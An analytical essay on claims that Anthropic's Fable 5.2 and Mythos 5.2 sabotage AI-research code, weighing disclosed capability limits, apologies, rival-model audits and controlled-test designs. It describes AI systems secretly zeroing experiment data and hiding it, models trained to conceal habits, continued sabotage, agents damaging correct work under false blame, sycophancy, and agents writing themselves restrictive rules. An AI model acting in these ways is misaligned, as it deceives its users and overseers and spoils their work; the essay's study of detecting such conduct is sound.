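Anthropic's warning that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category may understate how often the requests it blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 requests are attempts to build a competing model, and that the classifier catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it blocks 999 harmless requests. More than nine in ten refusals would then be mistakes, even though the classifier would classify about 99 per cent of all requests correctly.

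Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is 55 per cent less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe request by mistake (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Deutscher reports the figure in connection with the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so it may not apply to someone training a model.

Open refusals and visible fallbacks aren't sabotage, but the notices can still mislead developers. Fable 5.2's trained-in limit takes effect without a notice, so a developer who gets a notice about one kernel and none about the next may wrongly assume that the model wrote the second at full capability.

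### What the benchmarks measure

Fable 5.2 improved a great deal in areas that Anthropic did not hold back. Deutscher reports that it beat Fable 5.1 by more than 10 per cent on most of 14 benchmarks, including by 22 per cent on a test of scientific work at the command line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out a large gain over Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects.

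Breunig's evidence that Fable 5.2 trails GLM-5.3 in AI development comes from the leaderboard of a benchmark called ARIBench. The ranking is consistent with the limit Anthropic announced, but it can't show how much the limit reduces Fable 5.2's performance. Anthropic promised performance at the level of Opus 5.5, so Fable 5.2 should be compared with Opus 5.5 on the same tasks. If Opus 5.5 also trails GLM-5.3, the ranking is roughly what Anthropic told customers to expect. If Opus 5.5 scores well above Fable 5.2, the limit reduces performance more than Anthropic disclosed.

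Refusals could also lower a model's benchmark score without any loss of skill. Suppose the service refuses 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and the model solves 60 of the other 80. A rival that attempts all 100 and solves 65 will rank higher, even though it solves 65% of the tasks it attempts, compared with 75% for the first model.

A lack of progress over Opus 5.5 does not prove that someone held Fable 5.2 back. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 gained very little on some general benchmarks and a lot on others. Opus 5.5 still scored higher on two in which a judge grades a finished piece of work. Anthropic announced no limit on these benchmarks, so a flat score on an AI-research test could also reflect normal uneven progress.

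However, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) based this mainly on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Entrants win by improving the architecture, the training method and the kernels, so it tests both of the skills Anthropic says it limited.

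METR's speedrun result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description. If Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the old model in AI research, and Mythos 5.2 is at about the level of Opus 5.5, then Mythos 5.2 should have been only slightly better than the old model on such a task. One possible explanation is that METR's observations, which date from 23 September, concern an early snapshot that Anthropic may have trained further before release. If Anthropic added the limit later, METR measured the model without it. If the snapshot already had the limit, the limit still allowed a good deal of improvement. The speedrun also rewards patience and careful experiments, which Anthropic did not say it had restricted. Whichever explanation is right, the result is poor evidence that Anthropic had made the model generally bad at AI research.

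METR's evidence also has weaknesses. Part of it came from a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Kowalski cites a result that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests. Without the details of those tests, the result isn't evidence for either side. Quitting is sensible if a task is impossible or the model already has the data it needs, but it is a failure if the task requires a new experiment. Even a failure would be evidence of the limit's effect only if models without the limit quit less often on the same tasks.

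### Anthropic's safety reason

Anthropic says it is concerned that AI could speed up AI development. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* explains why this might be dangerous. As models take over more of the research, progress could become extremely fast just when companies should be most careful. Forethought is especially worried about progress that needs no extra computing power, because advances in algorithms and data are difficult to measure and control.

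Writing kernels and designing architectures are obvious skills to restrict for someone with this worry, because both let a company do more training on the chips it already has, and their effects multiply. A company that made its kernels twice as fast and halved the number of calculations its architecture needed could do four times as much training on the same hardware, and a government could not detect the increase by counting chips.

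There is evidence that the acceleration has begun. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate, published a few days before the launch, that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. At 1.9 times the speed, a year's progress takes a little over six months. METR had tested the early snapshot of the new model six weeks before it published this estimate, so the estimate may have come too late to influence the decision to limit the model. But Anthropic knew more about its own research than METR did, and could have reached a similar view earlier.

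Anthropic's public position on the danger shifted around the same time. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In September, it said in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. In November, it concluded in the new model's system card that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly because of METR's estimate. But the day after the launch, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

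An accuser could fairly ask why the danger justified limiting customers' models on 9 November if it didn't yet meet the company's own threshold. But waiting to slow down until the threshold had been crossed would mean acting late, so a limit set in advance is at least consistent with concern about the danger.

### The commercial reason

The alternative interpretation is that Anthropic is hindering competitors. Its terms of service and the "frontier_llm" category both single out work on competing models. This is an odd way to define a danger, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on who builds it or whether it competes with Claude.

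The restrictions on distillation have both a commercial and a safety purpose. Distillation lets a rival acquire some of Claude's skills far more cheaply than by doing the research, which hurts Anthropic's business. The resulting model may also lack Claude's safeguards.

One way to separate the motives is to look at who is affected by the limit. A skill that Anthropic left out of the model is missing for everyone, including approved Mythos users and any of Anthropic's own researchers who use the same version. That only partly answers Jeremy Howard's complaint in June that the company would keep the full-strength model for itself, because Anthropic also has models it does not sell. Deutscher mentions an unreleased one that Anthropic used on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year. Nothing in the announcement would stop Anthropic from training another version without the limit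 for its own research.

A proposal from IFP, an American think tank, might be a more even-handed policy. It suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power from that research to useful applications or safety. Such a rule would slow down that company. Anthropic instead announced a limit on the model it sells, while METR estimated that Anthropic's own research was running at nearly twice its earlier speed.

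The limit makes less sense as a purely commercial move, because it loses Anthropic some sales without slowing its rivals much. KIberblick advises developers who work on kernels or language-model architecture not to pay extra for Fable 5.2, since Opus 5.5 should be about as good. A serious competitor can use GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 or a model of its own. These alternatives also weaken the safety case, because the limit can do little to slow AI research in general unless other companies adopt one.

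Breunig responds to people who think the safety talk is a cover for anti-competitive conduct by asking, "Why not both?" He is probably right, but whether the limits amount to sabotage doesn't depend on the company's motive. A company would be deceiving its customers if it secretly spoiled their code, even to protect the world, but not if it openly sold them a weaker product out of greed.

### Whether the model still does its best

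A model is not sabotaging anyone if it has less skill but uses all of it. Whether this describes Fable 5.2 depends on how Anthropic trained the model to have the limit, and "limit advances" could refer to very different methods.

Much of a model's skill at writing kernels comes from practice in which the developer sets a task, runs the model's code, measures its speed and rewards faster code. Anthropic could have left most of this practice out of Fable 5.2's training. The model would then be like a good programmer who had never specialised in kernels, and its slow kernel would be an honest attempt.

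Anthropic could also have trained the model as usual and then adjusted its weights to remove some of what it had learned. The result would be much the same if the removal was thorough, but patchy removal might leave a model that writes some kernels very well and others poorly. A developer who saw both could easily suspect the model of holding back.

It would be much worse if Anthropic had rewarded the model for writing slow kernels when it could write fast ones. If Fable 5.2 then presented a slow kernel as its best work, that would be sabotage in the full sense, and Anthropic could not excuse it by announcing the model's "level".

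Anthropic's wording best fits missing practice, because a model without that practice never makes the advance. If Arbus's statement that Claude has not been trained to sabotage work is true, it also rules out the worst method. Outsiders can't confirm either point by using the model, because it may write the same slow kernel whether it lacks skill or is slowing the code on purpose. METR tested Mythos 5.2 through the ordinary developer connection, with some information from Anthropic. In its September report on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it had not tried to assess whether that model had particular alignment properties, such as honesty about its own work.

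### Where the limit might spill over

Some real requests are hard to place on either side of Anthropic's line between limited and unaffected work. Many image models use the same kind of layers as language models. If a developer asks Fable 5.2 to speed up such a layer in an image model, the purpose is ordinary machine learning but the work is kernel optimisation. The developer can't tell from the announcement whether to expect Claude's full ability.

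Anthropic has also changed which kinds of work it limits. In June it named chip design as one kind of work its hidden safeguard covered. In November it listed hardware development as unaffected by the training changes, although some kernel work for unusual chips still went to Opus 5. There may be good reasons for each decision, but a developer who learned the rules in June would have had to learn new ones in November.

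A model uses the same weights for all its work, so a change aimed at one skill can weaken another that depends on it. Anthropic says it ensured that this did not happen, but if it checked only with ordinary benchmarks, it could have missed a narrow loss. Suppose 2 per cent of ordinary machine-learning tasks depend on kernel skills, and the limit cuts the model's success on those from 80 per cent to 50. The average over all tasks would fall by only 0.6 of a point. That would go unnoticed on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where chance alone typically moves a score near 80 per cent by almost 2 points, but the people doing the affected work would notice the extra failures.

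Spillover of this kind could explain some disappointing results in low-level code, but it is a poor explanation for the faults Astropulse described. Caching text embeddings is elementary programming that Opus 5.5 can do. Even if the limit had lowered all of Fable 5.2's programming to the level of Opus 5.5, it would still have scored above GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode. The limit could have ruined a small image model only by pushing ordinary coding far below the level Anthropic announced, and the coding benchmarks show an improvement.

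### Whether disclosure is enough

Anthropic can say that it told customers about the limit on the day it released the model, named the two main examples and gave a level they could compare with a cheaper product. Every model is better at some things than others, and no company lists all the weak spots, so Anthropic told its customers more than companies usually do. The limit also applies equally to all customers, whereas in June a customer could get a strong answer to one question and a deliberately weakened answer to the next.

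The accusers can reply that Anthropic chose this weakness and knows roughly where it is, whereas ordinary weaknesses are accidental. A developer who asks for an optimised kernel and gets a mediocre one sees only code without caveats and a report that the work is done. The model may be unable to detect the limit, so it can't warn the user. Only Anthropic can give that warning, and most of the people who need it will not see a paragraph in a launch post.

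In June, Anthropic justified secrecy by saying that users could probe a visible safeguard. That reason doesn't apply to Fable 5.2's limits, because users can't get round a missing skill by rewording a request. Anthropic could therefore publish Fable 5.2's scores on kernels, architecture and related work alongside Opus 5.5's without weakening the limit. If Anthropic feared that a detailed list would help people recover the skill, that would suggest the model still had it.

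The accusers are right that customers deserve a clearer account of what the limit affects, but Anthropic did disclose it, if vaguely. If Anthropic has described the limit accurately, it sold a model that it openly said was no better than Opus 5.5 at a few kinds of research. Calling that sabotage would make the word apply to any product that its maker could have made better. The charge would be fair if Fable 5.2 had the missing skill but performed as if it lacked it, or if Anthropic knew that the limit damaged work it had told customers was unaffected.

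## What a model's apology or a rival model's audit can prove

A slow script can't show whether Claude lacked a skill or withheld it, so some accusers relied on AI models' assessments of the code. Schirano reported that Claude admitted fault when he confronted it, and Astropulse and Kozloski had Gemini Neon audit Claude's work. This evidence is weak because a model may give much the same answer about code written in good faith as about sabotaged code.

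### What an apology shows

Claude's admission of "a mistake", taken literally, counts against sabotage because a mistake is unintended. An accuser can answer that a saboteur would also call it a mistake, but then the admission isn't evidence for either side.

Breunig argues that a model "will almost always apologize, even if it made a good choice". He suggests pretending to be angry with a model after it has done excellent work, and predicts that it will give in. He blames this on the training that makes models follow instructions so closely. Wu and colleagues found that agents often go along with plausible but wrong suggestions, and an accusation can have the same effect.

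A model writes its apology from the text in its context. In a long job, that text may no longer include the record of the original decision, and a new session never had it. The model can then write a plausible account of what went wrong from only some code and an angry user's messages. That may be why Schirano, in the post that Pearl quotes, got no explanation.

Asking a model to explain itself can still help locate evidence. Breunig describes a developer, Jesse Vincent, who routinely asks models why they did something odd. Their answers often point to a stray piece of text from hundreds of lines earlier. If Claude says it kept the batches small because of a rule in its notes, the developer can check the notes. If the rule is there, it is good evidence, and Claude's answer only helped the developer find it.

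Claude's statements about its own training, in particular, are weak evidence. Breunig quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which researchers asked the model about its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The model endorsed the constitution, but added in every response that nobody should trust the endorsement because it had been trained on the document. A confession from Claude that Anthropic had trained it to sabotage research would have the same problem.

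### Experiments with false accusations

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames them for a fault. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks, and they ran 14 models on it in Claude Code. In every scored run, the work was correct before the accusation. The agent could see evidence supporting the work but couldn't reach the facts that would settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more information.

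In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The project's files show that someone approved the certificate, but only the provider's dashboard could show whether the manager is right. The certificate has no replacement, so removing it would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 secure connections to the site, all of which failed if the agent had removed the certificate.

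The results for six of the models show how widely they differed.

| Model | Accepted false blame, at least in part | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

These figures don't support Breunig's "almost always" for Claude, because both Claude models accepted false blame in fewer than one run in ten. The setting may explain some of the difference, since the agents had evidence in their favour and a model can say sorry without accepting that its work caused a problem. Mao and colleagues also didn't test Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. But if those models behave like Opus 5, a clear acceptance of blame is some evidence that the work had a fault, though not of whether Claude intended it.

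Opus 5 damaged correct work more than twice as often as it accepted blame. In about 59 per cent of the runs where it did damage, it had first cited the evidence that the work was sound. A developer who confronts Claude may therefore end up with worse code, and could easily take the new fault for more sabotage. If Claude rewrites its code after an accusation, that doesn't prove much either, because it sometimes does the same to good code.

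*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports that extra rounds of conversation worsen sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Jittham measured the increase in sycophancy as the rise in the share of reviews the models called genuine, which averaged 12.8 percentage points compared with a single question and answer. In the most relevant condition, the user contradicted whatever the model had said and asked it to reconsider.

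That is an indirect measure of giving in, since a model that switches from "genuine" to "invented" to please the user lowers it. The results for the individual models also average about 11.2 points, not 12.8. The share of all judgments in which a model dropped a correct answer under pressure is a more direct measure, and it ranged from 13 to 27.5 per cent. But this range is hard to reconcile with the other results. On average the models dropped a correct answer in 19.4 per cent of judgments and corrected a wrong one in 6.1 per cent, which should have lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points.

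The study is weak evidence about Claude in November for other reasons. The two Claude models in it, 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, were several generations old by then. None of the models wrote code or used tools. Spotting invented hotel reviews is also hard, and people do it only slightly better than chance. A model that is nearly guessing has much more reason to defer to a user who sounds sure than an agent does after running its code and seeing it pass its tests.

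### Records from before the accusation

A model's judgment of its work is more useful if the model records it before anyone complains. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this with five Gemini models. Before reading the user's reply, each model listed its main claims about the work, the checks behind each claim and how confident it was. It consulted the list when the user objected.

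In one experiment, the models reviewed fixed pieces of code, and a user then complained without saying what had failed. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met a requirement, so the drop did not show which parts were faulty. The models wrongly changed their verdict on 12.2 per cent of the requirements that the code met when they did not have the list, and in one case out of 6,130 when they did.

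Another experiment showed that the list helped much more when the models made it before reading a complaint. The models received mistaken complaints about 75 sound reports and calculations. They spoiled 41 without the list, 34 when they made it after reading the complaint, and 9 when they made it beforehand. They still acted on valid complaints, fixing 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the list and 24 without it.

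The newest model in the experiment, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of its 15 sound drafts even without the list, while Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 of its drafts. Findings about older models may therefore overstate how easily current models give in. Bui didn't test Claude.

In the November dispute, Claude's notes and reports from the time of the work should therefore carry more weight than its answers to an angry developer a month later. The Keeper records are more interesting than Schirano's confessions partly because Claude logged the restriction on skin tone before anyone had accused it of anything.

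An admission can also be true. Anthropic found a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced data that an experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. That admission was useful because a researcher could check whether the data had been replaced. Denials need checking too. Researchers trained the 56 models in Anthropic's *AuditBench* to have hidden habits and not to confess them. Since models can be trained this way, a denial from Claude can't clear Anthropic.

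### Asking a model to look for sabotage

Kozloski told Gemini Neon what to look for and whose work to suspect. A model asked to look for sabotage may report a slow loop, an outdated comment and a missing test as signs of it, when it might simply have listed them in a general review of the same code.

An auditor can find questionable decisions in any large project. If a programmer could reasonably question one decision in every 500 lines, a project of 50,000 lines would contain 100 such decisions, and an auditor could write an alarming report from the worst ten. Some of those might be serious faults, but an auditor can't tell from the code alone why anyone made them.

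Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much the wording of a request changes a model's code review. They gave eight models 435 pieces of code with a security flaw and 435 without one. In one comparison, they kept the code the same and asked the models either to "verify" that it followed secure coding guidelines or to "identify potential violations" of them.

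Asking for violations made every model raise more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 23 percentage points more of the clean code, GPT 5.2 flagged 14 points more and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 points more. The models also caught more of the real flaws, but Claude's detection rate rose by only 17 points, less than its false-alarm rate did. The request mostly made the models more likely to call any code flawed. When a model changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable, it often still couldn't identify the actual flaw.

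Gemini was more sensitive to the stakes. Its false alarms were about 21 points higher when the request stressed the damage a missed flaw could do than when it stressed the benefit of clearing safe code. Other hints affected the models unevenly. Claude's false alarms were 32 points higher when the researchers said an earlier automated check had marked the code vulnerable than when they said it had marked the code safe. Gemini's were 5 points higher, and GPT's were 11 points lower. A developer who mentions that other people have already caught Claude sabotaging them is giving a similar hint, but the study didn't include Gemini Neon, so these results don't show how far the hint would sway it.

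All these requests concerned security flaws, which are a property of the code. A model asked to find sabotage must also judge the motive, and the code contains less evidence against a wrong answer about that. I therefore expect the wording of a request to affect the answer more when it is about sabotage, but the study has no figures on this.

### How often model reviewers are wrong

Language models also reject correct code when nobody has hinted at a problem. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked whether the code did what the task required. On one of the three sets of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26 per cent of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 36 per cent when it also had to explain and fix any problem. For GPT-4o the figure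 rose from 26 to 73 per cent.

People who suspect sabotage tend to ask for an explanation and a repair, the kind of request that produced the most false rejections. It also reduced Claude's rate of approving faulty code on the same tasks, from 2.4 per cent to 0.6. But many of the explanations for rejecting good code were confident but wrong. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without an example that would make the program fail, and another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

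Those tasks were short, and some of the models were old. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding security flaws in large working projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. In nine projects written in C or C++, 40 of the 54 warnings from Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 were false alarms, compared with 2 of the 22 from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

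Codex's score is probably inflated, because the researchers used Codex to label the warnings as true or false and then checked samples by hand. Still, the gap in scores shows that an AI audit's findings are weak evidence on their own. Depending on the auditor, most of them may be real or most may be wrong, so the developer has to check each one.

A rival's model may also rate code lower because it differs from what the model would have written. Jin and Chen cite earlier research suggesting that models acting as judges can favour answers that resemble their own. Gemini Neon could therefore mark Claude's code down even if it had no bias towards Google. Nobody has published how often Gemini Neon reports sabotage in code known to contain none, and its reports are very hard to interpret without that figure.

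### What a positive audit adds

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of codebases written with Claude contain sabotage. An auditor told to look for sabotage reports it in 99 per cent of those, but also in 90 per cent of the rest. The results for 10,000 codebases would be as follows.

| | Sabotaged | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports sabotage | 99 | 8,910 | 9,009 |
| Audit reports none | 1 | 990 | 991 |
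| All codebases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,009 developers who receive an alarming report, 99 are right to be alarmed. That is about 1.1 per cent, so the audit has moved the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to 1.1. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of sabotage after a positive report:

(0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011.

Although the auditor catches almost every saboteur, its positive reports are weak evidence because it reports sabotage almost as often in honest code. The ratio is 99 to 90, or 1.1. After one positive report, someone who initially thought sabotage was as likely as not should move only from 50 per cent to about 52. Someone who started at 1 per cent would need 49 positive reports on the same codebase, with independent errors, before sabotage became more likely than not. Running Gemini Neon 49 times would not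 meet that condition, because it would probably misread the same code in the same way each time.

The developer would learn more from a clean report by an auditor this suspicious than from a report of sabotage. Only one of the 991 codebases that passed the audit is sabotaged, so a clean report would lower the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The starting figure of 1 per cent is debatable. UK AISI, the British institute that tested earlier Claude models, found no unprompted sabotage, though all the models sometimes left work partly done, which an auditor might mistake for sabotage. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in 2 to 3 per cent of simulated tasks, often because they were overeager. The rate of sabotage fell close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed hints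 that encouraged it. An accuser could reasonably start higher than 1 per cent because of what Anthropic did in June. But whatever the starting figure, the audit in this example would raise it very little.

A reliable auditor must not flag honest models as saboteurs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a test at Anthropic, included honest models for this reason. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This showed that the auditors could tell the two kinds apart, though the test was easy because it had only five models and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide.

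Tools that monitor a program's behaviour can raise far fewer false alarms. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a tool that looks for backdoors, or hidden ways into a program, by comparing how the program behaves before and after a change. On 432 legitimate changes, each tested 20 times, it raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs, or 0.2 per cent. It wouldn't detect a badly chosen learning rate, but its warnings would deserve more attention than those of an auditor that flags nearly everything.

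### What the accusers can establish anyway

The slow script wasted 40 hours of computing, whether or not the fault was deliberate. Model audits also find real problems. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code found 127 of 155 known security flaws in Java programs, far more than the traditional tools did. Even if Gemini Neon's theory about Claude's motives is worthless, it may well be sensible for a developer to have it review Claude's code.

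Speed is especially easy to check. Anyone with both versions of Astropulse's software could time them on the same machine with the same settings. If the timings matched the gain he reported and the pictures were equally good, the gain would be real, even though an auditor with a possible bias had suggested the repair.

Jin and Chen propose much the same check for disputed code. They run both the original and the reviewer's repaired version through the same tests. If the original passes and the repair fails, the reviewer was wrong. If the repair fixes a real failure, the developer has found a fault and can begin to investigate how it got there.

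### Evidence that would count for more

The most useful evidence would be something honest agents rarely produce. Suppose a developer tells Claude to compute the text embeddings once and store them. Claude writes a script that recomputes them on every pass, then reports that it stored them. Anyone can reproduce the fault by running the script. The fault violates the developer's instruction, so it isn't a matter of taste, and Claude's report to the developer was false.

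This could still be an accident. The session log could show whether the agent knew the storage was broken when it wrote the report. UK AISI found that in most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had already begun, its reasoning didn't match its output. A reviewer who has only the finished code can't make that comparison.

The fault would be even stronger evidence if it kept appearing in Claude's AI research but not in similar work outside AI or in the same job done by other companies' agents. Ordinary carelessness would then be a much less plausible explanation, although a trained-in limit could still be the cause if the task needed one of the limited skills.

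If, again with invented figures, a fault with all these features appeared in half of sabotaged projects and in one in 200 honest ones, it would be 100 times as common in the sabotaged projects. Finding it would raise a 1 per cent starting probability of sabotage to about 50 per cent. Kozloski's records come closest to this standard, but the published accounts don't mention anyone giving another company's agent the same instructions to see whether it also drops the preferences about skin tone.

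## How a claim of sabotage could be tested

A convincing test needs many runs of the same tasks on several companies' models, because an agent can do the same job well one day and badly the next. Giving Keeper's instructions to another company's agent once would not settle much. The experimenter must also control whether the work looks like AI research, since most of the accusers think this triggers the damage.

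### The same job under three labels

An experimenter can test for sabotage by giving Claude the same files, half-finished code and instructions several times, changing only the project's description and a few names. For example, the task might be to finish a program that reads a million text files, removes the duplicates and packs the rest into larger files that a computer can read quickly. The description could say that the program will prepare training data for a frontier language model, prepare data for a small spam filter, or move a newspaper's old archive to new storage. If Claude consistently does worse when the files are for the frontier language model, the description or names must be the cause.

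Each run should start in a fresh session with a randomly chosen label. The models should include Fable 5.2, which has the trained-in limit, and Opus 5.5, which doesn't. Testing GPT-6 Astra and Gemini Neon as well would show whether other companies' agents fail in the same way. The experimenter also needs many different tasks, because 300 runs of one task show only how the models handle that task.

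Some tasks should require the limited skills. A kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers could be part of a language model, an image model or a weather forecasting program, so testers can also give it all three labels.

Other tasks can't be disguised. A newspaper archive wouldn't plausibly need a pretraining pipeline for a thousand chips, and the code might trigger a hidden safeguard like the one in June however the task was described. For these tasks, the experimenter can only compare Claude with its rivals, which is weaker evidence because different companies' models have different strengths.

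The experimenter should write the scoring tests before any agent starts work. For the text files, the tests would count lost files and remaining duplicates and time the program. Programmers should then review the code for faults that the tests missed, without knowing which model wrote it or which label it had, and after any names and comments that reveal this are removed. They should also compare each agent's closing report with the test results to see whether the agent hid any faults.

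### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When the work gets worse | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or hidden degradation | When the same job looks like frontier AI research, and only with Claude | That the work is sound |
| Trained-in limit | When the job needs the limited skills, under every label | The true result, such as the kernel's actual speed |
| Ordinary errors | Under every label and with every company's agents, especially on unfamiliar work | Sometimes something false, about equally often under every label |
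| Overcaution | Mostly on long jobs, under every label | Often nothing, but the log contains a rule the agent made itself |
| Refusal or visible fallback | When a classifier flags the request | That the service blocked it or passed it to another model |

The experimenter should count refusals and fallbacks separately, so that open blocks don't pass for hidden failures.

If Anthropic has described the trained-in limit accurately, Fable 5.2 should do about as well as Opus 5.5 on kernels and clearly better on most other programming. The accusers would have a much stronger case if Fable 5.2 wrote a fast kernel for the weather forecast and a slow one for the language model, because the fast kernel would show that it had the skill.

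Overcaution could still look like sabotage if the words "frontier language model" led an agent to write itself a restrictive rule. The experimenter would have to read the logs to find the rule. Whether the result was sabotage would then depend on the rule's purpose and whether the agent concealed it.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose Claude fails 20 per cent of jobs under the newspaper label and 30 per cent under the frontier label. That difference would matter to customers, but chance could easily hide it or produce a similar one in a small test. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing one that doesn't exist. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly

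*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With failure rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 runs in each group. Testing three labels would take about 870 runs for each model, or nearly 3,500 for four models.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. If the frontier label doubled Claude's failure rate from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 runs per group would be enough, but detecting a rise to 25 per cent would take about 1,090. Showing that the label raises Claude's failure rate more than a rival's takes more runs than detecting the same rise in Claude alone. If Claude's rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent and the rival's stayed at 20, the experimenter would need about 540 runs in each of the four groups.

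Running each model once, as in Astropulse's uncontrolled comparison of two image models, provides very little evidence about which is less reliable. If Claude and a rival each fail 20 per cent of the time, a single pair of runs will show Claude failing and the rival succeeding 16 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.8). If Claude fails 30 per cent of the time and the rival still fails 20 per cent, the same result will appear 24 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.8). Seeing it once should therefore make an observer only slightly more confident that Claude is worse.

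Comparing failure rates is a poor way to look for rare sabotage. If Claude spoiled one extra frontier job in every hundred, raising its failure rate from 20 to 21 per cent, the experimenter would need about 25,500 runs in each group to detect the difference. Reading the logs would require far fewer runs. At that rate, 300 frontier runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled job, and its log might show the agent planning the damage.

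### The first controlled test of Claude

Xinya Du, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, has already run a small experiment of this kind. KIberblick describes 295 sessions in which Claude Code, using Opus 5.5, did the same tasks under three framings. In the first, Claude received only the task. In the second, Du also told Claude that the code would become training material for a new language model. In the third, Du added that no human would check the result.

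One task came from KernelBench, a set of problems in which the agent has to speed up parts of a model by writing its own kernels. Du counted a success only if the code compiled, gave the right answer and ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software for this work. In the other task, Claude had to find an error that Du had planted in the training code of a small language model.

Claude took more steps under some of the framings, but Du couldn't show that the results got worse, as *Sabotiert Claude beim Coden?* (Schock, 2026) also reported. The extra steps could reflect extra checking as easily as reluctance. They do show that a few sentences about a project's purpose can change how Claude works on it, which is reason enough to run a larger test.

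The experiment was too small to rule out a harmful effect. If Du divided the sessions evenly among the three framings and two tasks, each group had about 49 sessions. A test of that size would detect a real rise in failures from 20 to 30 per cent about one time in five.

Both tasks were also AI research under every framing. If Claude sabotages any AI research it recognises, it could have done so even in the sessions with no added text, and Du would have had no clean baseline. The second framing resembles distillation, which Anthropic restricts, so Claude might react to it but not to someone training an image model. Du didn't test Fable 5.2 or a rival agent in these sessions, so the experiment can't show what the trained-in limit does or whether other agents react the same way.

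### What CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike used the same basic method on a larger scale to test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, including work on databases, websites and cryptography. The researchers told the model whom it was coding for, using 121 different descriptions. In one, the customer was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the descriptions was relevant to the code the model had to write.

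CrowdStrike sent every combination of task and description five times, giving 250 answers for each description and 30,250 in all. With no description, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the description said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the description mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

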